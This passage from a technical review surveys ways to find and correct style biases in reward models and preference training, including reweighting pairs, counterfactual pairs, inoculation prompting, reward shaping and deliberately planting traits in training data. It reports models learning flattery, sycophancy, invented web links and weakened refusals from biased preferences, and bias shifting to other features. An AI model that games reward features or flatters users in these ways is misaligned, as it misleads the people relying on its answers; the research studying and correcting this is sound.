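With sorting, the method removed nearly all of the preference without lowering average accuracy. Without sorting, it did more damage than deleting the pairs.

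Removing a reward's correlation with a style can leave the model with a preference against that style. Suppose answers with bold type are better by 0.3 points on average. To keep A uncorrelated with bold type, the model would have to subtract about 0.3 points for the bold type itself, and a plain answer would then beat the same answer with bold type. The 54.5% figure shows no sign of this in UltraFeedback, but it could happen in a dataset where the format does accompany better content.

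### Teaching the model to reject the style

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs instead. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Arena. Because the feature appears only in the rejected response, each new pair lowers the weight the model gives it.

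Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The averages combine large improvements with some losses. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The smaller changes could be chance, because people judged only 100 pairs per feature. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy may also have risen because the new pairs reduced the weight on both features, even though the reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often. A developer could avoid this by measuring people's preferences first and correcting only the features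 that the reward model favours more than people do.

The new pairs are also less efficient than they could be. The jargon is added to the response that was already rejected, which may also have worse content. If the reward model already ranks the pair confidently because of the content, training on the pair hardly changes the weight for jargon. Pairing the chosen response with a copy of itself that has more jargon would avoid this, because the two would differ only in jargon.

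### Reweighting the pairs

Wang and colleagues neither deleted pairs nor wrote new ones. Their method, called patterning, gives each existing pair a weight according to its estimated effect on a benchmark. They used it to reduce the preference for rich style in the Gemma reward model that they had tested on RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. It works as follows:

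1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Sample 400 slightly altered versions of it that still fit the data well.
3. Measure each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench.
4. Look for losses that vary together. If the versions that fit a certain pair better also do better on hard comparisons, that pair probably teaches something useful for them.
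5. Calculate the smallest change in weights that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones.
6. Train a new reward model with those weights.

Most weights stayed fairly close to 1, but 5.3% came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones. Richer style also had less effect on the log-odds of picking the correct answer. The effect shrank from 1.1 to 0.2 when the correct answer had the richer style and from 1.2 to 0.5 when the incorrect answer did, a combined reduction of about two-thirds.

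Part of the drop in accuracy on easy comparisons is expected from a successful correction, since the original model got some of them right only because the correct answer was longer. Normal comparisons, where accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and the newer benchmark RewardBench 2, where it fell by 1.4, are fairer measures of the harm. A reward model that judges content well can do well on both easy and hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite a Skywork V2 model that scores 97.0% on easy comparisons and 86.5% on hard ones, but it comes from a series trained on 26 million curated pairs, far more data than the correction requires.

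The improvement varied by subject. Accuracy on hard programming comparisons stayed at 29%. On chat questions, accuracy was 65.5% when the correct answer had the richer style and 65.9% when the incorrect answer did, so the model no longer favoured richer style on average. But accuracy was 74.3% when the styles matched, so style differences still caused errors, sometimes in favour of the richer answer and sometimes against it.

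Accuracy fell most on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the correct answer was long and the incorrect one was a short refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels in 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

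A more detailed target with separate goals for each subject avoided most of this loss. It raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

### Would weighting by length have been enough?

The patterning weights tend to be lower when the chosen response is longer, with a correlation of −0.23. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether they could get the same result from length alone. They made a pair's weight fall steadily as the chosen response became longer relative to the rejected one, and left pairs with extreme length differences unchanged. These results come from single runs, so the patterning figures differ slightly from the averages above:

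| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only version scores highest on hard comparisons, but it now does worse when the correct answer has the richer style. Its preference for rich answers has become a preference for plain ones, and it lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. However, this form of length weighting was crude, because the researchers set its strength to match patterning's weights and didn't tune it. They acknowledge that a gentler version might do better.

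Patterning takes a lot of computing. Estimating the effects of the pairs took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but a developer can reuse the weights for related models. The weights raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

The experiment uses RM-Bench both to supply the target for the weights and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a partial check, because the researchers looked at its scores when they chose their settings.

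### Correcting a finished reward model

Some corrections need no retraining. SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features in a reward model's internal activity that respond to Markdown, the markup behind headings, lists and bold type. It suppresses those features whenever the model scores a response. In its best result in the main tests, accuracy rose 10.3 points on hard comparisons, fell 5.5 on easy ones and rose 1.6 overall. On another model, the gain on hard comparisons reached 13.2 points when Sun and colleagues used samples from RM-Bench to choose the features. SteerRM takes far less computation than patterning, but it needs an autoencoder that fits the underlying language model.

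Two other corrections deal with length. Fein and colleagues compare the reward model's internal activity for long and short responses to the same prompt, and remove the average difference from the last layer. Huang and colleagues fit a curve that predicts the score from length, then subtract the prediction from each score.

Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on five reward models by using the models to pick the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But among responses to the same prompt, three of the four newer models ended up with a preference for short answers that was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for short or long ones.

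Suppose, for example, that 100 extra words raise the score by 0.1 points among answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts, the slope is 0.5 points per 100 words, because questions that need long answers also tend to get high scores. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words removes the correlation across all prompts but leaves a slope of −0.4 among answers to the same prompt, and the choice between those answers is what matters when a policy learns.

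With this correction, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On school mathematics problems, one model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate. Fein and colleagues' correction did better on AlpacaEval, moving the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models and improving the selected answers for four of them. Its advantage may come from comparing responses to the same prompt.

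### The bias may move somewhere else

Lamparth and colleagues object more broadly to corrections that target a single feature. Style features correlate with one another and partly with quality, so if a correction stops rewarding one, training may push the policy harder toward another. They call this reward bias substitution. They argue that the usual tests can't detect it because those tests score a fixed set of responses, while the damage appears in the trained policy's new responses.

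The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of confident wording, both features follow a normal distribution, and β is 1. Training then moves the average of each feature by its own weight plus the correlation between the features times the other feature's weight. The table shows these shifts, in standard deviations, for two starting models. In one, longer answers hedge more (a correlation of −0.5), and in the other, the features are unrelated.

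| Starting model | Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers hedge more | Original | +0.75 | 0 |
| Longer answers hedge more | Length weight removed | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Features unrelated | Original | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Features unrelated | Length weight removed | 0 | +0.5 |

In the first model, the reward for length kept the policy less confident, so removing it makes the policy more confident even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. In the second model, removing it affects only length. Both cases use the same two reward models, so their scores on any fixed test set would also be the same.

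Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They classify a correction by what happens to the quality of the policy's answers and to the unwanted features it didn't target:

| Quality of answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Other unwanted features change |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

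They construct four starting models for which the same correction leads to these four outcomes, even though every measurement on the fixed responses is identical. Even knowing the true quality of every fixed response wouldn't help predict the outcome, nor would adding more test pairs, unless those pairs come from the policies before and after the correction.

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss a substitution, but not how often this happens. In practice, fixed tests are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after PPO. They also prove that measuring quality and the other features on the policies' own responses is enough to tell the outcomes apart, but this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes.

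### Does the training experiment show substitution?

The main evidence is an experiment where a per-token penalty made a small Llama model less accurate on factual questions and slightly more confident. The results for the weaker penalty and the starting model help interpret this result. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

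| | Starting model | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty clearly did harm that a check of answer length would have missed, but it is less clear that the harm came from removing a bias. Without a penalty, training made answers only 12 tokens longer, so the reward model hardly encouraged length in this run. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their starting length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to separate from chance with four runs per setting. The stronger penalty did the clear damage. It made answers much shorter than the starting model's, so it rewarded brevity as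 well as cancelling any preference for length.

The changes also differ in size, with confidence rising by 0.04 and accuracy falling by 15 percentage points. More confident wording doesn't by itself make answers wrong, so something else must have changed too. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation, that the penalty discouraged hedging, is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. They didn't test whether the reward model scored the more confident answers higher during training, or whether the policy refused to answer more often. Sycophancy, another feature they tracked, showed no significant change.

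They also looked for conditions that would make substitution possible. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward for brevity could therefore encourage siding with the user, although this correlation doesn't show that it would.

### How the corrections fare against the objection

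Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none of the reports included enough information to rule out substitution. For five corrections, answer quality fell in at least one setting. These included the two length corrections that Lamparth and colleagues retested. Another twelve improved the policy's answers, but their effects on a stated set of other features weren't reported. The remaining thirteen weren't tested for whether they improved the policy. These gaps in reporting don't show that substitution took place.

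The evidence for the corrections above is also incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues penalised only bold type, they didn't report whether the preference for lists changed. That result would have been useful because OffsetBias, an earlier debiased model, favoured lists more than the model it came from. When Zhang and colleagues penalised both formats, both preferences fell. They used their debiased reward model to rank existing language models, which doesn't show what a policy would learn from it.

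Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that a combined version of the counterfactual training improved the results for length, jargon and vagueness together. This makes the reward model less likely to shift from relying on one of these features to another, but the result doesn't cover other features or a policy's own answers.

Patterning has the clearest side effect. Lamparth and colleagues point to the lost accuracy on harmless questions, which could mean that the correction removed useful information or that it shifted the preference towards short refusals. The experiment with the 2,112 pairs suggests that most of the loss occurred because reweighting had suppressed the examples that teach a model to answer such questions. It also shows that a fixed benchmark can reveal some side effects if it covers the right kind of response. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy, which they name as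 a natural next step.

A high score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee that a reward model is unbiased either. The Skywork V2 model used in the length-penalty experiment scored 86.5% on hard comparisons. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a separate test of the same model by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found ten features that it rewarded but a strong AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Fixing the model's remaining length bias would still leave a policy with other ways to raise its score.

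### What a reply would need to show

To reply convincingly, researchers would start by training two policies from the same language model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. Best-of-n selection would take less compute as a first test. They would then have to show that the second policy's answers are better, using people or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's preferences. They would also need to measure features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If the correction targets emoji, it would be sensible to measure exclamation marks, cheerful phrases and flattery too.

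The outcome can depend on the starting model, so the comparison should include at least two models from different families. It should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a correction that halves every difference in score has the same effect as doubling β. The policy might then use fewer emoji only because training is weaker.

Testing the correction at several strengths would help explain a bad result. If removing half of the measured preference improves the answers and removing all of it makes them worse, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes them worse, the feature probably carried useful information about quality. In the length-penalty experiment, this test would include penalties just large enough to cancel the extra 12 tokens, with enough runs to detect a small loss of accuracy.

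## How can an unwanted style be found and blocked in preference training?

Developers can correct for a style only if they know that the data reward it, and they can't write a script to count a style they haven't noticed. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search the data before training, using a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that separate chosen responses from rejected ones. They then compare four ways to stop DPO from teaching a model a concept on the list.

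### Listing the differences

They searched Dolci, an open dataset of 259,922 preference pairs, in five steps:

1. Run every response through a language model and record how often each of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features is active.
2. Group the features that tend to occur in the same texts. This gave 814 groups, each standing for a broader concept.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response was chosen. This gave 512 groups of pairs about similar things.
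4. For each feature in a concept, give a pair +1 if the feature is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response only, −1 if this is true of the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over the concept.
5. Compare the average inside each group of pairs with the average for all other pairs, and keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data.

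Step 3 ignores the labels because groups based on them would already contain the differences that step 5 is meant to test.

The method can miss emoji in two ways. An emoji feature that is active on only two tokens of a 300-token answer falls below the 1% threshold. Also, step 5 compares each group with the rest of the data, so a preference for emoji that is equally strong for every subject gives a difference of zero. Developers should therefore count familiar styles directly and use the autoencoder to look for unfamiliar ones.

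A second version of the search first groups the prompts by concept, then looks for differences between chosen and rejected responses that are specific to each group. This can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless ones.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured which concepts became more or less common in its answers. The main search's predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes, and the prompt-based search's explained 58%. Goodfire, the interpretability company that released the research, presents this as a way to predict, before training, what DPO will amplify. However, the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the 90% may not hold for other kinds of prompt. The search has the advantage of not needing a list of suspected behaviours. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*,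 a concurrent study, describes another prediction method that works only if the developer knows which type of behaviour to test for.

### What Dolci was teaching

DPO on Dolci, a preference dataset made by the research institute Ai2, made the model use more bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Some pairs also rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the share of harmful responses on safety tests rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. Ai2 (2026) acknowledges that training which improves a model overall can weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

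The prompt-based search found narrower habits. In one physics pair, the chosen answer tells a frustrated user that their concern is "profoundly valid" before it explains what a photon is, while the rejected answer starts with a definition. The table shows three of these habits, each measured on 100 prompts:

| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
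| Invented web links in answers about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in physics answers (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

Only the reduction in links was statistically significant. The researchers deleted all 9,732 pairs in which a pattern search found a link in the chosen response, but this prevented only 15% of the increase in links. They think such habits are hard to isolate because they overlap with broader ones. For example, the remaining pairs may still have rewarded long lists of resources, and the model could already put links in them.

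### Four ways to block emoji

Suppose the search shows that a dataset rewards emoji, and the two egg answers are one of the pairs in that dataset. Ordinary DPO can fit the pair's label only by changing the policy, and part of that change makes emoji more likely. Each intervention is meant to reduce that part of the change.

The simplest way to block an unwanted style is to filter the data. A developer can drop every pair in which only the chosen answer has emoji, or use token filtering, which removes the emoji and keeps the rest of the pair. Training on the chosen egg answer without its two emoji would still reinforce the cheerful tone. In a related experiment on a harmful behaviour, Goodfire also tried swapping the chosen and rejected labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs instead of removing them.

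Inoculation prompting adds a request for the style to the prompt during training. For emoji, the request begins "Use emoji liberally throughout your response", and the policy gets it whenever either response in the pair has emoji. The starting model, which DPO uses for comparison, gets only the original prompt. Suppose the request multiplies the likelihood of the cheerful egg answer, relative to the plain one, by 1,000. At β = 0.1, the cheerful answer's implicit reward then starts 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69 points ahead. P is 0.67 instead of 0.50, so the update is a third smaller. The policy can also learn to use emoji only when asked, and the developer removes the request after training.

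In activation steering, the developer calculates the average difference in the model's internal activity between responses with and without emoji, and adds this difference to the policy's activity during training. This pushes the policy towards emoji, so it already gives the emoji response a high probability and has less to learn from the preference label. After training, the developer stops adding the difference.

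Reward shaping subtracts a style score from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the style, and λ sets how much to subtract. In DPO, the correction goes inside the loss:

loss = −ln σ(gap in implicit reward + λ × (s_chosen − s_rejected))

This is Park and colleagues' length correction with the style score in place of length, and it works in the same way.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the correction changes the weight of emoji from 0.85 to 0.85 − λ. Setting λ to 0.85 therefore removes the reward for emoji, while setting it to 2 would teach the model to avoid them. If the emoji response won every pair, no λ could remove the reward completely, but a large λ would slow the learning. At λ = 4, the factor 1 − P starts at 0.018 instead of 0.5.

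### Planting traits on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues tested the interventions on known targets, the traits they had planted in 5% of Llama 3.1 8B's training data. Each model had one trait: goblin metaphors, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or avoidance of conflict. An AI judge measured how often each trained model showed its trait, compared with a baseline SFT model trained on unmodified data.

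After training on the planted data, one model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to OLMES, a collection of mostly mathematics and reasoning tests, although only one training prompt in 20 had involved them. All four interventions made the traits much less common than they were after ordinary DPO on the planted data, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. When asked to explain the lung disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, the goblin model described "tiny, sneaky goblins" making clumps in the lungs. With reward shaping, the model described clumps of cells, like tiny balls of cotton.

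Token filtering was the least reliable method for the broader traits. A filter can easily remove the word "goblin", but formality also depends on sentence structure, which remains after words like "henceforth" are gone. Overconfidence is partly a lack of hedges, which a filter can't fix by removing words.

The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew which trait to look for, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted pairs and the examples they used to locate the trait in the model's activity. The resulting detectors were almost perfect. Inoculation prompting also did worse when the researchers tried to restore the refusals that DPO on Dolci had weakened. It gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it.

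### Removing one formatting habit at a time

They next tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from learning formatting habits from the unmodified Dolci pairs. Each run targeted one of bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables, and they used a text search to count all five in the model's answers to OLMES. They scored the results from 0%, the rate after ordinary DPO, to 100%, the rate before DPO.

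Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally with little loss of accuracy, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers detected the style. The simplest method, which compares average activity with and without the style, detected emoji best. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for emoji but only 0.52 for bold type.

All the methods also reduced habits they didn't target. Some detectors trained to find one habit seemed to respond to formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective, but they removed less of the targeted habit. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder may have separate features for bold type in Markdown and in LaTeX, so using only one would miss bold type in the other format.

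These side effects make the overall comparison harder to interpret, because it averages over runs that targeted different habits. A method that suppresses all formatting scores well, even though a developer who wants fewer emoji may want to keep tables. The experiment showed little sign of the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues warn about, since the other formatting habits generally became less common too. However, it didn't measure flattery or confident wording. It also measured style mostly on reasoning questions, so the results may differ for casual chat.

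### Making a model more playful

Reward shaping can also strengthen a style. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make a model more playful across all the Dolci pairs, and measured its average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks. The baseline was 43.1%, from ordinary DPO:

| Strength of shaping (λ) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −1.4 |
| 8 | −3.3 |
| 16 | −6.9 |
| 32 | −10.7 |

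The model became more playful as λ increased, but it lost accuracy at every step. At the highest setting, accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from a baseline of 25.5% to 0.3%.

Shaping the poetic style reduced accuracy much less when the researchers applied it only to about 6,400 pairs whose chosen response was creative writing. Average accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline even at λ = 64. In one reported run, the model also gained 40 Elo points on a creative writing benchmark, and its answers to other prompts hardly changed. The smaller loss may come from choosing suitable pairs or from changing only 2.4% of all pairs. Shaping the same number of random pairs would have helped separate these explanations. The result still suggests that developers should limit a style correction to the prompts that need it.

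### Keeping the mix of preferences stable

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to stop a style from growing with each round of online training by keeping the mix of preferred qualities constant.

The researchers had GPT-4o infer which qualities had decided the labels of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It chose one of five options in each of five areas; for style, these were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. They then trained classifiers to predict these qualities from the prompt, and adjusted the predictions for each new batch of prompts to match the original mix. For example, if vividness had decided 10% of the original labels but the classifier predicted it for 20% of new prompts, the adjustment would lower its share to 10%.

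A language model turned each prompt's assigned qualities into two differently worded instructions. The policy wrote one response following each instruction, and DPO then trained it on the pair, with an instruction included. The table compares the model before and after four rounds of 5,000 prompts. SPA, the method the researchers built on, labels new pairs with the policy's own implicit reward.

| Method | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval | Average length (characters) |
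|---|---|---|
| DPO before the online rounds | 9.9% | 1,409 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| SPA | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Instructions with random qualities | 11.6% | 1,211 |
| Instructions with predicted qualities | 12.5% | 1,226 |
| Instructions with predicted and adjusted qualities | 15.2% | 1,187 |

Most of the reduction in answer length seems to come from using instructions at all, because answers were almost as short when the instructions named random qualities. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the shorter answers to their method's success in preventing bias. Using instructions resembles inoculation prompting, because the policy can associate a style with the instruction that asked for it. The adjustment does seem to improve the win rate, which rose by 2.7 points when the researchers added it.

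The method can preserve only the qualities on its list, which doesn't include emoji. Emoji could therefore become more common in answers that count as vivid without changing the measured mix of qualities. If the original labels favour a style too much, the method also preserves that bias.

### Letting people correct the inference

A vote for the cheerful egg answer doesn't show whether the reader liked the emoji, the tone or the advice about the cold tap. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses this by showing people what a preference model infers from their choices.

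A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth for films. It also compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use these judgements to find the direction that matches the dimension in a numerical representation of the text. After a person makes a choice, the program shows the three most relevant inferences about their preferences in plain language. In one version the person can keep or remove each inference, and in another they can change its level, such as from "love" to "indifferent".

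The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. With choices alone, a model limited to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one limited to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Feedback on the inferences had smaller effects:

| Type of feedback | Further change in accuracy, dilemmas (points) | Further change in accuracy, films (points) |
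|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The drop of 0.7 points was not statistically significant. People still preferred the taste summaries that used their feedback, even for films in the keep-or-remove version, where predictions didn't improve. Someone's agreement with a stated preference is therefore not enough to show that it predicts what they will choose.

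For chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues produced dimensions such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance but didn't test them with people. These dimensions overlapped more than those in the other domains and captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15–17%. If the method worked for chat, a reader who chose the egg answer because of the cold tap could remove the inference that they like playful answers before a reward model learned from it.

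### Auditing a small emoji dataset

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs that are meant to teach helpfulness. Half of the prompts are small talk and half are how-to questions. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer starts by counting emoji on each side:

| Where the emoji are | Small talk | How-to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only in chosen | 150 | 270 |
| Only in rejected | 50 | 30 |
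| In both | 230 | 120 |
| In neither | 70 | 80 |

When only one response in a pair has emoji, it wins 75% of the time in small talk and 90% for how-to questions. In the emoji-only model, these rates give weights of 1.10 and 2.20. The developer also compares the number of emoji in pairs where both responses have them, and counts words, exclamation marks and personal stories.

The developer then makes counterfactual pairs by taking 200 emoji answers from each half of the data and deleting the emoji from a copy of each. Readers compare the two versions. For how-to questions, they prefer the emoji version in 96 of the 200 pairs, which is consistent with no preference. For small talk, they prefer it in 124 pairs, or 62%, so emoji seem to help there, though less than the labels suggest.

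The two halves therefore need different treatment. For how-to questions, the developer deletes the emoji from both responses in each pair. This keeps all 500 pairs, whereas dropping every pair with emoji would leave only 80. Before training, readers vote again on a sample of the edited pairs to check that the labels are still correct.

The developer decides to keep some emoji in small talk because readers like them. A 62% preference corresponds to a weight of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, so reward shaping with λ = 1.10 − 0.49 = 0.61 would lower the weight to 0.49. Here s should be 1 for any response with emoji, however many it has, so that adding more doesn't increase the reward.

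Finally, the developer trains one policy on the original pairs and another on the edited ones, then gives both policies and their starting model 500 new how-to questions:

| Share of answers with | Starting model | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 12% | 61% | 18% |
| Exclamation marks | 20% | 48% | 41% |

The edits prevented 88% of the increase in emoji, (61 − 18)/(61 − 12), but only 25% of the increase in exclamation marks. The rest of the emoji increase may have spread from small talk. The smaller effect on exclamation marks suggests that the chosen how-to answers still train the model to sound cheerful, even without emoji. The developer would now ask readers to compare cheerful and neutral versions of the same instructions. If they don't prefer the cheerful ones, the next run could subtract a cheerfulness score on how-to questions, starting with a small λ and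 checking that the instructions remain correct.
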